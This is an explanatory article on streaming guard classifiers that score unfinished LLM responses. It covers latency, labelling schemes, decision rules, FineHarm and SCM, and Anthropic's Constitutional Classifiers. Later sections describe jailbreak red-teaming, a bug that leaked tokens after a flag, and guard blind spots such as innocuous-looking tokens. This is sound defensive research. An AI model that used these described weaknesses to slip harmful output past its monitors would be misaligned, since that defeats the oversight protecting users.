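# Guard models that score the risk of unfinished text during decoding

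## Why unfinished text needs its own guard, and how the guard runs during decoding

A guard model is a classifier that estimates whether text entering or leaving a language model is unsafe, for instance because it gives working instructions for a weapon or encourages self-harm. Companies that offer chatbots run guards alongside the model because safety training does not prevent every harmful answer. A streaming guard scores an answer repeatedly while the language model is still writing it.

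The generator is the language model whose output the guard scores. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁ it has already produced, the generator computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one as yₜ, appends it and repeats until it picks the token that ends the response. Engineers call this loop decoding, and they call the response written so far the prefix. Chat products usually show each token as soon as it arrives, because the whole answer can take a while. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measured 9.8 milliseconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and 99.2 milliseconds for the 70-billion-parameter version. At that speed, the larger model needs about a minute and forty seconds to write 1,000 tokens.

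### The trouble with waiting for the end

Many guards, including Meta's Llama Guard, are full-response moderators, trained to judge complete responses. A streaming product that uses one has two bad options. It can hold the answer back until the guard has judged it, which leaves a user of the larger Llama model looking at an empty screen for 100 seconds. Or it can show tokens as they are generated and withdraw the answer if the guard flags it, but by then the user may well have read it.

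Screening only the prompt would avoid the problem, but it lets too much through. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a harmless question about a pesticide's toxicity, where the response turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. The paper also points to systems that search the web or call other software. In these systems, the generator takes in text that the user didn't write, and an attacker may have planted instructions in it.

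The obvious workaround is to run a full-response moderator on the prefix every few tokens, as if each prefix were a finished answer, but this takes a lot of computation. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) simulated it in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* with their own full-response moderator. They cut each response into chunks of 32 tokens and, after every chunk, resubmitted the whole text up to that point. A response of 1,024 tokens has 32 chunks, so the moderator processes 16,896 tokens, more than sixteen times the length of the response. Their streaming guard scores each token once, and its running time grew nearly in proportion to response length.

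It also makes the verdicts worse. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained four ordinary classifiers on whole responses and then ran each of them on growing prefixes. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of harmless responses when it had the complete text and about 37 per cent when it worked through prefixes. For the classifier that suffered least the figure rose from 3 to 9 per cent. (The size of the model may not be to blame: the 7-billion-parameter classifier was also weaker than its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling on complete text.)

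Part of the reason is that the classifiers were trained only on finished text. Another part is that every prefix they check is another chance to be wrong. If a moderator wrongly flags one harmless prefix in a thousand, makes these errors independently, and checks after every token, it will at some point flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent, of harmless 500-token responses. Errors on neighbouring prefixes are surely correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but even a tiny error rate per prefix can still lead the moderator to flag an unacceptable share of harmless responses.

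### The control loop

Streaming guards differ a good deal in what their developers trained them on. The loop in which they run is much the same everywhere:

1. Before the response starts, the guard processes the prompt, in some systems together with a written safety policy, and stores the result. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming guard of Zhao and colleagues, also gives the prompt a verdict of its own, and the surrounding software may end the conversation there.
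2. The generator emits a token.
3. The guard takes in that token, updates its stored state and returns a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 for the prefix as it now stands.
4. The software applies a decision rule, which turns the risk scores up to this point into an action.
5. The system continues with the next token, holds text back before display until the guard has cleared it (as *SentGuard* (2026) does with whole sentences), stops the response, or redirects it by changing the choice of the next words. Unless it has stopped, it returns to step 2.

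Step 3 takes little computation because the guard reuses its stored state. A typical language model processes text from left to right, so what it computes for token t depends only on the prompt and tokens 1 to t. It can keep those intermediate results and add to them instead of starting over. Lenin and colleagues' guard took about 22 milliseconds per step whether the response was 128 or 1,024 tokens long.

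Steps 4 and 5 are choices for whoever runs the product. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a streaming guard with only two actions, continue and block, and an unsafe judgement leads directly to a block. Lenin and colleagues treat the guard's output as a signal and leave the action to the application, which might stop the stream, replace the rest with a safe ending, or let the response finish and send it for review. Li and colleagues add two options, regenerating the answer or switching to another model. Lenin and colleagues also latch the verdict, so once the rule has fired, the response stays classified as unsafe however low the later scores are.

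Steps 2 and 3 overlap in time, because the generator computes token t+1 while the guard scores token t. Kavumba and colleagues compare their speeds with the ratio ρ = r/g, where r is the guard's time per decision and g is the generator's time per token. If ρ is below 1, the score for token t arrives before token t+1 is ready, so the guard adds no delay for the user. If ρ is above 1, a display that waits for the guard shows text at the guard's pace, while one that doesn't wait shows more tokens before the system can act. Kavumba and colleagues estimate the number of these extra tokens as ρ, rounded up, minus 1.

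Seven versions of the StreamGuard guard model took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and all of them ran faster than both Llama generators. The margin was smallest for an 8-billion-parameter guard beside the 8-billion-parameter generator, where ρ averaged 0.969, leaving very little slack for a slow step.

Published speeds can understate how long a conversation waits for its score. Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream, which looks far faster than StreamGuard, but that figure is the 23.7 milliseconds of one step divided by the 64 conversations the guard handles in it. Each conversation still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds. If the generator needs 99.2 milliseconds per token, the score arrives before the next token. If it needs 9.8, ρ would be about 2.4 and two further tokens would get out first, though this pairing is rough because the two teams used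 different software. The two-token estimate also assumes the guard can start on each token immediately. At ρ = 2.4, a guard falls further behind throughout the response unless it processes waiting tokens together.

If the display doesn't wait for the guard's score, it has already shown token t by the time the score is ready, and even a fast guard cannot take that token back. Speed also doesn't help if the score is still low because the text so far shows no sign of risk.

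### What an opening leaves undecided

Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". It could continue by mentioning a licence and then refuse to help further, or it could become a textbook overview of the type of reaction involved. It could also continue with a list of reagents and quantities, which would make it a usable procedure.

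Suppose a generator continues this opening a hundred times, producing 60 refusals, 25 overviews and 15 procedures. A guard that sees only the prompt and the opening has the same input in all hundred cases, so it gives them all the same score. Stopping here would cut off 85 acceptable responses along with the 15 bad ones, while continuing would let the 15 procedures begin. Training can't change this, because the information that would distinguish the cases doesn't exist yet. Better training can only help the guard reach the right score soon after the continuations diverge.

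Existing guards block some safe responses and miss some harmful ones. Wang and colleagues describe streaming guards that block a response at the word "overdose" in the phrase "how to overdose", although the response is about preventing overdoses. They also describe attackers exploiting the opposite error, in which a guard misses a harmful response because its tokens look innocuous and the harm is clear only from the whole response.

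Knowing the prompt resolves some of these cases. Whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is alarming depends on what the user asked for, so Lenin and colleagues give their guard the prompt as context while scoring only the response. Other cases stay ambiguous even with the prompt, because the same question can lead to either a refusal or a set of instructions.

### Already unsafe, or likely to become so

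A developer training a guard on prefixes has to decide which of two quite different things a prefix's score should measure.

One kind of score measures whether the text is already unsafe. On this view, each unsafe response has an onset, the point where it first becomes unsafe, and the right score is 0 before the onset and 1 from there on. The onset need not be near the start. Lenin and colleagues mention responses that open by declining to help and then explain how the thing is generally done. The onset is where the explanation begins, and the response counts as unsafe despite the earlier refusal.

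The other question is whether the text is likely to become unsafe. Here the right score is the average verdict on the finished response, taken over the ways in which the text might go on. Kavumba and colleagues write it, in slightly simplified notation, as

V(x, prefix) = E[ O(x, prefix + continuation) ],

where O is a judge that gives a completed response a harm score between 0 and 1, and the expectation E runs over plausible continuations. For the synthesis opening above, with a judge that gives 1 to procedures and 0 to everything else, V is 0.15. Their own example is "To build a bomb, first you must". Nothing in those words is yet an instruction, so a guard for the first question may score them as safe. A guard for the second should score them high if most continuations would be harmful.

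Text that has become unsafe stays unsafe, so a perfect answer to the first question can rise from 0 to 1 but never fall back. The forecast V can go down as the response continues. For the synthesis opening, it drops to nearly 0 once the model has declined and stopped. V also depends on which model writes the continuation. If a model without safety training continues the same opening, perhaps 70 of the hundred continuations are procedures. V is then 0.70, but the answer to the first question is unchanged.

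Zhao and colleagues, who train their guard on the first question, ran into this difference when they made their labels. Sampling continuations helped them find where the harm began, but they warn that a language model may continue a harmless prefix with harmful text. They therefore had a second model assess only the prefix, with instructions not to guess what might follow. Kavumba and colleagues think a guard should learn the risk estimated from continuations, which Zhao and colleagues treated as an overestimate to correct.

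A guard that answers the first question correctly never interrupts a response that is still safe, but it cannot fire before the first unsafe token appears. A guard for the second question can fire earlier, but it will sometimes cut off text that contains nothing unsafe and would have stayed safe to the end.

### Kinds of error, and the rule that turns scores into a stop

A guard either flags a response at some point or never does, so the usual classification terms apply to whole responses. A false positive is a safe response that the guard flags, and a miss is an unsafe response that it never flags. Precision (P) is the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, and recall (R) is the share of unsafe responses that the guard flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

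If a guard checks 1,000 responses, 100 of them unsafe, and flags 80 of the unsafe ones and 45 of the 900 safe ones, its recall is 80 per cent and its miss rate is 20 per cent. Its false positive rate is 5 per cent (45 of 900). Its precision is 64 per cent (80 of the 125 flagged responses), and its F1 is 71.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Zhao and colleagues report that their streaming guards score about two points lower in F1 than their full-response moderators, and they attribute the gap to partial context and the need for speed.

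Many papers report a "macro F1", but the term has more than one meaning. Li and colleagues average the F1 for harmful responses with the F1 for harmless ones, while Lenin and colleagues average the F1 for harmful responses over six test sets.

Streaming adds timing errors. A trigger is premature when the guard flags a prefix whose response would have stayed safe. This counts as a false positive, but nobody can confirm it in live use because the guard stops the response before it is finished. Tests avoid this problem by running the guard on responses that have already been generated in full. Detection is late when the guard flags an unsafe response only after unsafe text has appeared. F1 still counts this as a success, so timing has to be measured separately.

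How often each error occurs depends on the decision rule as well as the scores. Here is an invented eight-token response that mentions a weapon in passing at token 3 and starts giving instructions at token 6, the onset. The scores are what the guard would return if nothing intervened.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
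| One score of at least 0.70 | – | – | stop | | | | | |
| Two such scores in a row | – | – | – | – | – | – | stop | |

With a single threshold of 0.70, the system stops at token 3, before any harm. The rule that needs two high scores in a row doesn't stop at token 3, because the next score is 0.35, or at token 6, because the previous score is 0.22. It stops at token 7. If the display shows each token immediately, the user has by then seen two tokens of the instructions, which makes this a mild case of late detection.

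The single threshold looks better on the harmful response, but worse if the response turns harmless after token 5, with scores of 0.18, 0.10 and 0.06 to the end. The first five scores are the same, so the single threshold still stops at token 3, which is now a false positive. The two-in-a-row rule never fires. Raising the single threshold to 0.85 would also have avoided stopping at the spike, and would have stopped the harmful version at token 7. The better remedy depends on the kind of false alarms that occur in practice. Requiring two high scores in a row helps against short spikes, however high, and a higher threshold helps against long stretches of middling scores.

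Zhao and colleagues use the two-in-a-row rule and call it debouncing, after the technique that keeps an electrical switch from registering one press as several. The rule can never fire on a harmful answer of a single token, so Lenin and colleagues' system stops on either one score of at least 0.975 or two in a row of at least 0.70. Their rule also fires at token 7 on the harmful sequence above.

Li and colleagues instead stop the response once k tokens in total have scored above the threshold, whether or not they are adjacent. With k = 2, this rule would stop the harmful sequence at token 6. The count never resets, so a long safe response with a few scattered spikes can still reach the limit. In their tests, raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. They leave k to the operator, and suggest a small value for a children's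 product and a larger one for customer service, where a needless interruption does more damage to the business.

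## Labelling harmful words in the Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues built their own guard, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), because ordinary classifiers did badly on prefixes. The worst of them used Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba. Its macro F1 was 92.75 on finished responses but 78.60 on prefixes, because of the false alarms described earlier. Its recall on benign responses, the share it did not flag, fell from 93.29 to 63.18 per cent.

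This follows fairly directly from training on finished text. The classifier is a language model with a new output layer, which reads the model's internal state at the last token of the text. In training, that token is always the end of a complete response, where a refusal is clearly recognisable. When the classifier runs on a prefix, the last token may be the fourth word of a sentence, and the output layer has not been trained to score text at that point.

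Li and colleagues expect such classifiers to stop harmful responses late, but their results suggest more false alarms. On prefixes, the 7-billion-parameter classifier's recall on harmful responses rose from 92.28 to 98.44 per cent, while its precision fell from 91.57 to 67.87 per cent.

The team tuned the decision rule for each classifier, trying thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and requiring between 1 and 10 tokens to reach the threshold. The best setting for this classifier was the strictest, ten tokens at 0.9, and the false alarms persisted, so isolated errors don't explain them. Because that setting was at the edge of the range, an even stricter rule might have done better, and 78.60 may slightly understate how well the approach can perform.

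### How FineHarm got its word labels

Training a guard at every token requires a label for every token, so Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs. Its main source is WildGuard, an existing collection from which they took 8,338 harmful and 29,564 benign responses by nine language models. To get more harmful text, they used an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 to answer jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, as well as WildGuard prompts that had received benign answers. They labelled each new response by majority vote among Google's Perspective service, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard. This raised the number of harmful responses to 14,064.

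The number of benign responses stayed at 29,564, so the uncensored model seems to have contributed only harmful ones. If so, it wrote about 40 per cent of the harmful responses, and a classifier could score somewhat better just by recognising its style. The vote probably favoured blatant cases too. On FineHarm's test set, Perspective caught 60 per cent of harmful responses and OpenAI's service 53 per cent, and a response needed a vote from at least one of them to reach a majority.

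The word labels came from a three-step procedure:

1. A language model splits each response into sentences and labels each sentence harmful or harmless.
2. The team discards responses whose sentence labels contradict the label of the whole. A harmful response must contain at least one harmful sentence, and a benign response none.
3. Software tags each word's part of speech. In harmful sentences, content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives get a harmful label. All other words count as harmless.

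One response in the dataset advises the reader to "Employ tools like keyloggers or malware to obtain the victim's password". Step 3 labels "employ", "tools", "keyloggers", "malware", "obtain", "victim" and "password" as harmful, and "like", "or", "to" and "the" as harmless. "Tools" would get the opposite label in a sentence about gardening. When the generator has written only "Employ tools", nothing harmful has appeared yet, so the label for "tools" depends on words the guard hasn't received. In responses to harmful prompts, which make up nearly all harmful responses, the procedure marked 46 per cent of sentences and 33 per cent of words as harmful.

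FineHarm's labels can change from unsafe back to safe within a response, at the next function word or harmless sentence. A boundary label is safe before the onset of harm and stays unsafe from then on. FineHarm's labels identify the words that supposedly carry the harm but don't show whether the prefix as a whole has become unsafe.

Li and colleagues also tried three other ways of labelling. The simplest was the inherited label, which gives every token the verdict on the finished response. Another compared an uncensored model with its safety-trained counterpart and marked the tokens to which the two gave very different probabilities. For the third, GPT-4o-mini deleted as few words as possible to make a response harmless, and the deleted words became the harmful ones. The team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter SCM on each set of labels:

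| Labelling method | False positive rate (%) | Miss rate (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited label | 5.7 | 3.2 | 95.38 |
| Difference between two models | 17.4 | 0.8 | 89.92 |
| Deletion by GPT-4o-mini | 5.6 | 9.0 | 92.76 |
| Part of speech | 2.1 | 2.0 | 97.91 |

The inherited label came second, which is surprising given how crude it is. One FineHarm response sorts some numbers, writes a poem about the ocean, explains how to break into an email account and gives a recipe for an omelette. Inherited labelling gives the recipe the same harmful label as the hacking instructions. The part-of-speech labels still cut false alarms by more than half. A little of that lead may come from selection, because their results in the comparison almost exactly match the model's final test results, which suggests that the team compared the methods on the test set.

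All these figures measure verdicts on whole responses, so they can't show whether the right words are labelled harmful. Li and colleagues inspected samples from the rejected methods by hand and found them unconvincing. A security team at Ant Group later inspected FineHarm itself and described "substantial noise" in its labels in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). That report introduces a competing benchmark, but it also raises a more basic objection: harm often lies in how words combine, and a single word has no stable label. Li and colleagues concede much of this, writing that their heuristic may miss complex semantic factors.

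### Two scorers and a three-part loss

SCM comes in three sizes, built on versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each has two small output layers on top of the same network. The token scorer returns a score at every token, given the prompt and the response so far. The whole-response scorer scores the complete response using only the state at the last token. It helps with training, and the team removes it before the guard is used.

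Training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic

L_tok penalises token scores that differ from the word labels, and L_hol penalises a whole-response score that differs from the response's label. Both are standard cross-entropy losses. L_logic penalises disagreement between the two scorers, and α and β set the weights.

The consistency term encodes a rule: if the response is harmful, at least one of its tokens is harmful. A response breaks the rule only if it is harmful and none of its tokens are. Write c_hol for the whole-response score and c_tok for the highest token score. If the two are treated as independent probabilities, the chance of a violation is c_hol · (1 − c_tok), so the chance that the rule holds is

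P = 1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_tok,

and L_logic is −ln P. (Independence is a rough assumption, as both scores come from one network.)

Suppose the whole-response score is 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2. Then P = 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28, and the loss is 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.8, P becomes 0.82 and the loss drops to 0.20. Training therefore raises at least one token score. Lowering the whole-response score would also reduce this loss, but it would increase L_hol when the response is harmful.

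The rule works in only one direction, so it barely penalizes a high token score in a response scored as benign. With a whole-response score of 0.1 and a highest token score of 0.9, P is 0.99 and the loss is 0.01, although the scores differ by as much as they would if the values were swapped. Li and colleagues say that every token of a benign response should also count as benign, but this term hardly enforces that. The word labels in L_tok do so instead. Consistent with this reading, SCM raised frequent false alarms in their tests when α was set to 0, which removes the word labels from training.

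Removing the other parts mostly led to misses. Without the consistency term, the miss rate of the 7-billion-parameter SCM rose from 2.8 to 7.6 per cent, and macro F1 fell from 97.45 to 96.13. Without the whole-response scorer, the miss rate rose to 18.6 per cent and macro F1 fell to 90.78. The 1.5-billion-parameter version lost more from removing the consistency term (5.4 points) than from removing the scorer (4.1), so the exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight.

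### Counting harmful tokens

In use, SCM applies the running count from the previous section. It stops the response at the first token i for which

(number of tokens j ≤ i with score c_j ≥ θ) ≥ k,

where θ is the threshold for a harmful token. A larger k buys precision at the cost of recall, and for the main results the team chose k = 4 at all three sizes, with θ at 0.6 or 0.7.

A running count of high scores works well when labels switch repeatedly between harmful and harmless. If the token scorer reproduced FineHarm's labels perfectly and each word were one token, the scores for the keylogger sentence would be high at "employ" and "tools", low at "like", high at "keyloggers", low at "or" and high at "malware". The count would reach four at "malware", stopping the response after six words. A rule that required four high scores in a row would never stop this sentence, because function words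 separate the high scores before they reach four.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives some support for requiring more than one high score. It reports that guards that rely on the single highest token score tend to react to keywords, and that requiring several stretches of text to support the verdict detects more harmful exchanges at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. SCM's count only partly meets this requirement, because all four tokens can come from one sentence, as they do here. In training, SCM's consistency term also uses the single highest token score.

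When SCM-7B, the largest version, stops a response, it usually does so at a noun or verb. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it attends to harmful actions and their objects. But the labels mark only content words as harmful, so a guard that had learned only that pattern would stop at the same kinds of word. A more interesting example is a response that calls poaching illegal and damaging, continues with "However", and then offers a step-by-step guide. They report that SCM detects the "However", which it wouldn't learn to do from the labels alone.

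### What the test set can show

The main results are macro F1 scores on a held-out tenth of FineHarm:

| Size of Qwen2.5 | Ordinary classifier, finished responses | Ordinary classifier, prefixes | SCM, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

SCM nearly matches the ordinary classifier's performance on finished text at the two smaller sizes and beats it at the largest. It wins at 7 billion parameters in large part because the ordinary classifier of that size was weak even on finished text.

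SCM also stops early. On average it had processed 18 per cent of a harmful response when it stopped, and it stopped about half of them within the first 10 per cent. Harmful responses in FineHarm average 416 words, so 18 per cent is roughly 75 words. Li and colleagues don't compare these stopping points with the first harmful word, so the figure doesn't show how much harmful text a user would have read. For *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and found that SCM-7B tended to stop before it. They attributed this to overreaction to keywords. However, they were promoting a rival guard, and SCM-7B could also have correctly predicted the harmful text that followed.

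A guard can stop early for a less impressive reason, namely that the prompt gives the answer away. Of FineHarm's 12,837 harmful responses, 12,677 answer harmful prompts. Of its 16,245 benign responses, only 6,091 do. A trivial rule that ignores the response and flags it whenever the prompt is harmful would therefore do tolerably well. Its figures can be worked out from these counts and set beside the measured ones:

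| | Recall, benign (%) | Recall, harmful (%) | Precision, harmful (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if the prompt is harmful | 62.51 | 98.75 | 67.55 | 78.34 |
| Ordinary 7-billion classifier, prefixes | 63.18 | 98.44 | 67.87 | 78.60 |
| SCM-7B, prefixes | 97.72 | 97.19 | 97.12 | 97.45 |

The first two rows agree to within a point in every column. This could be a coincidence, but it would also happen if the ordinary classifier, when run on prefixes, flagged nearly every response on a harmful topic, including refusals. Early in a response, the topic is often clearer than anything else. Flagging by topic would also explain why the errors were false alarms rather than late stops.

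SCM clearly does better than the trivial rule. It flags 2.3 per cent of benign responses, so even if all these false alarms were on benign answers to harmful prompts, it would flag only about 6 per cent of those answers. It must therefore be using the response, but it may need to learn only something quite simple from it. If most benign answers to harmful prompts are refusals, a few words are enough to tell them from compliance, and that alone could explain many of the early stops. (Lenin and colleagues, working with HaloGuard 2.0, test whether a guard is judging the prompt.) Harmful answers to harmless prompts have little effect on the results. The whole dataset contains only 160 of them, so the test set should contain about 16, and SCM-7B could miss them all and still have its reported recall.

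The way FineHarm was built probably also made false alarms rarer. Discarding responses with contradictory labels removed 9 per cent of the harmful responses but 45 per cent of the benign ones. Each discarded benign response had at least one sentence labelled harmful by a model that was instructed to mark merely "sensitive" sentences too. Such a filter would remove text like harmless answers about overdoses or violent crime, which is also the text most likely to set off a guard. The training and test sets both went through this filter, so the false positive rate of 2.3 per cent is for benign text with little that looks alarming. Even HateBERT and ToxDectRoBERTa, two older classifiers for abusive language, scored 94.57 and 96.85 on the finished responses after the team retrained them on FineHarm.

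SCM-7B scores much lower on other data. Li and colleagues tested it on ToxicChat, which is drawn from real conversations with a chatbot. It reached a macro F1 of 70.08 and missed 57 per cent of the harmful examples. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech and harmless statements, its macro F1 was 70.88 and it flagged about a quarter of the harmless examples. Some loss was inevitable because the datasets define harm differently, and SCM-7B still beat both older classifiers on each dataset.

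Fang and colleagues tested SCM-7B on three collections of labelled model responses. Its F1 for unsafe responses was 59.8 on SafeRLHF, 83.4 on BeaverTails and 80.4 on Aegis2.0, an average of 74.5. The three sizes of Qwen3Guard's streaming guard averaged between 74.6 and 77.0 on the same tests. SCM-7B is therefore roughly level with the smallest of them, and its 97.45 on FineHarm is a poor guide to its performance on responses from other sources.

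## Constitutional Classifiers and the label of the finished response

Li and colleagues compared ways of labelling prefixes, and the inherited label, which gives every prefix the verdict on the finished response, ranked second. Anthropic used that label to build a streaming guard and later ran versions of the guard on live traffic.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model to answer the great majority of forbidden questions in some field. They focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone without expertise would need many detailed and correct answers to make progress on such a weapon, so a trick that works on one question is of limited use. One classifier checks the prompt, and another, the output classifier, scores the response at every token. Unlike Li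 and colleagues' SCM, the output classifier doesn't take the prompt as input.

### From a list of rules to training examples

The constitution lists, in plain English, content to block and content to allow. The version for chemical weapons blocks help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted list is much longer and includes school chemistry, soap making and workout plans. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money. The classifier should let those through and leave them to the model's own safety training.

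The team turns the list into training data in four steps:

1. A language model that Anthropic trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes prompts covering the categories on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless responses to them.
3. Another language model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known attacks.

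The team doesn't have to label these texts by hand because it knows which kind it asked for. It also adds harmless prompts and responses collected from contractors.

Adding harmless examples generated from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40 per cent, even though the training data already included the contractors' harmless texts. These examples help the classifier catch attacks because they allow a lower threshold. A classifier trained on little ordinary chemistry gives it high scores, so the team has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down, and more attacks get through.

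### One verdict for every prefix

The output classifier is a fine-tuned language model with an added output layer. Its score at each token estimates, from the prefix alone, whether the full response will be harmful. The system stops the stream as soon as one score exceeds the threshold.

Let y be the verdict on a response of T tokens, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Under the inherited label, the target for the prefix ending at token t is simply y, for every t from 1 to T. Sharma and colleagues minimise

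L = λ · L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ),

where pₜ is the prediction at token t. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln pₜ for a harmful response and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It is there for regularisation, that is, to discourage the network from fitting quirks of the training examples, and λ sets its weight.

A developer could instead attach the verdict only to the last token. *Kelp* (2025), which describes a guard that reads the generator's internal states, argues that this teaches a guard to be right only at the end. Such a guard may stop a harmful response too late, and it may also raise false alarms because training doesn't constrain its earlier scores. Li and colleagues' ordinary classifiers, trained this way, did raise false alarms.

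### When the label is right

The inherited label looks wrong for much of the text it covers. Kavumba and colleagues object, correctly, that it marks words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they open an unsafe response. But the same words also open safe responses, where they are labeled 0, and training averages over both cases.

Suppose a prefix occurs n times in the training data, k of them in unsafe responses. If the guard gives it the score s, these occurrences add

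−k ln s − (n − k) ln(1 − s)

to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = k/n, the share of responses with this opening that ended up unsafe. For the synthesis opening discussed earlier, with 15 procedures among 100 responses, the best score is 0.15. This is the forecast V that Kavumba and colleagues want a guard to learn. An inherited label is in effect a future-risk label estimated from one continuation, the one that happens to be in the dataset, whereas they sample several for each prefix.

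Training sets contain a far higher proportion of unsafe responses than live traffic does, so the scores overstate the real risk. Say half the training responses are unsafe, compared with one in 10,000 in live use. If "The" is equally common at the start of safe and unsafe responses, its score will be 0.5 when the real risk is 0.0001. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response is unsafe, given its opening, are the overall odds multiplied by how much more often that opening occurs in unsafe responses than in safe ones. Changing the mix therefore multiplies the odds for every prefix by the same factor. The ranking stays the same, and the operator can correct for the change by raising the threshold. This correction works only if the safe responses in training resemble those in live use, and the unsafe ones do too.

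### When it misleads

The average k/n is a reliable estimate only when n, the number of training responses that share the prefix, is large, and only short openings recur often. After about twenty tokens, nearly every prefix in a training set is unique. Then n is 1, and the score that minimises the loss for that prefix is exactly 0 or 1, whatever the text contains. The network can give a better estimate only by generalising from similar prefixes. If it memorises instead, it learns to score a harmless paragraph as harmful because a harmful procedure happened to follow it. A 500-token response supplies 500 labels, but all of them are copies of the single label for the finished response, so long responses add less information than the number of labels suggests.

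A guard can overestimate the risk of a harmless opening if that opening occurs mostly in unsafe training responses. If "Certainly! Here is a detailed guide" opens 90 unsafe responses and 10 safe ones, the guard learns to score it 0.9. That score is correct for the training set, but in live use the phrase mostly introduces guides to tasks like baking bread or filing a tax return. Raising the threshold enough to let the phrase through would also let through some harmful procedures. Collecting more examples from the same source would only reinforce the 0.9 score, because the proportion of unsafe responses would stay about the same.

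This kind of skew arises easily when different models write the safe and unsafe responses, as probably happened in Li and colleagues' dataset, FineHarm. Sharma and colleagues have one model write both, which should reduce the skew. But their additional harmless texts come from elsewhere, so some differences in style probably remain.

### Training on the highest score

The live system ends a response as soon as one score exceeds the threshold, so its decision depends on the highest score so far. Sharma and colleagues therefore train on the same quantity, replacing pₜ in the loss with the cumulative maximum, mₜ = max(p₁, …, pₜ).

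If a guard scores the five tokens of a harmless response at 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the cross-entropy of the direct scores adds up to 2.03. With the cumulative maximum, the total is 6.54, because the 0.8 applies at four positions instead of one. The cumulative maximum therefore penalizes brief false alarms more heavily, and these are also a serious problem in live use.

The change also pulls the guard away from forecasting, which follows from the formula although the paper doesn't draw it out. Suppose the synthesis opening fills the first 10 tokens of responses that are 100 tokens long. In the 85 acceptable responses, the opening's score remains the maximum to the end, so training penalises it at all 100 positions. In the 15 procedures, a higher score for the opening reduces the loss at only 10 positions, because the guard can score the procedure itself highly once it begins. The best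 score for the opening is then

(15 × 10) / (15 × 10 + 85 × 100) ≈ 0.017,

down from 0.15. A guard trained like this keeps its score low on an ambiguous opening and raises it once the harmful part starts. It has moved much of the way from predicting harm to recognising it, without anyone having labelled where the harm begins.

However, the maximum gives a training signal only to the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. The team starts with the direct scores and gradually shifts to the cumulative maximum, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training. *ADTGuard* (2026), which introduces a later streaming guard, lists the cumulative maximum among several remedies for the mismatch between labels for whole responses and scores for single tokens. Another remedy is to smooth the scores, as Anthropic's successor system does.

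### Attacks on the first system

Sharma and colleagues ran a human test and an automated one, on different systems. The human test used a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions. One report at first seemed to succeed, but the team found that a software fault had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a response.

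Simon Willison objected on his blog that a method that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Nine reports did answer more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, although none answered more than five in full detail. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, acknowledges that a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

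The prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for use in a product. The automated test used a more practical system, with smaller classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. On 5,681 attack prompts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data, this system cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. However, nobody adapted these attacks to the system's responses. The team also chose its thresholds to maximise detection on its own jailbreak dataset, which may have slightly inflated the result.

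The team replayed a tenth of the prompts from the human test. With only the model's own safety training, 14 per cent succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding the streaming output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The output classifier thus stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, but the input classifier had already stopped most attacks.

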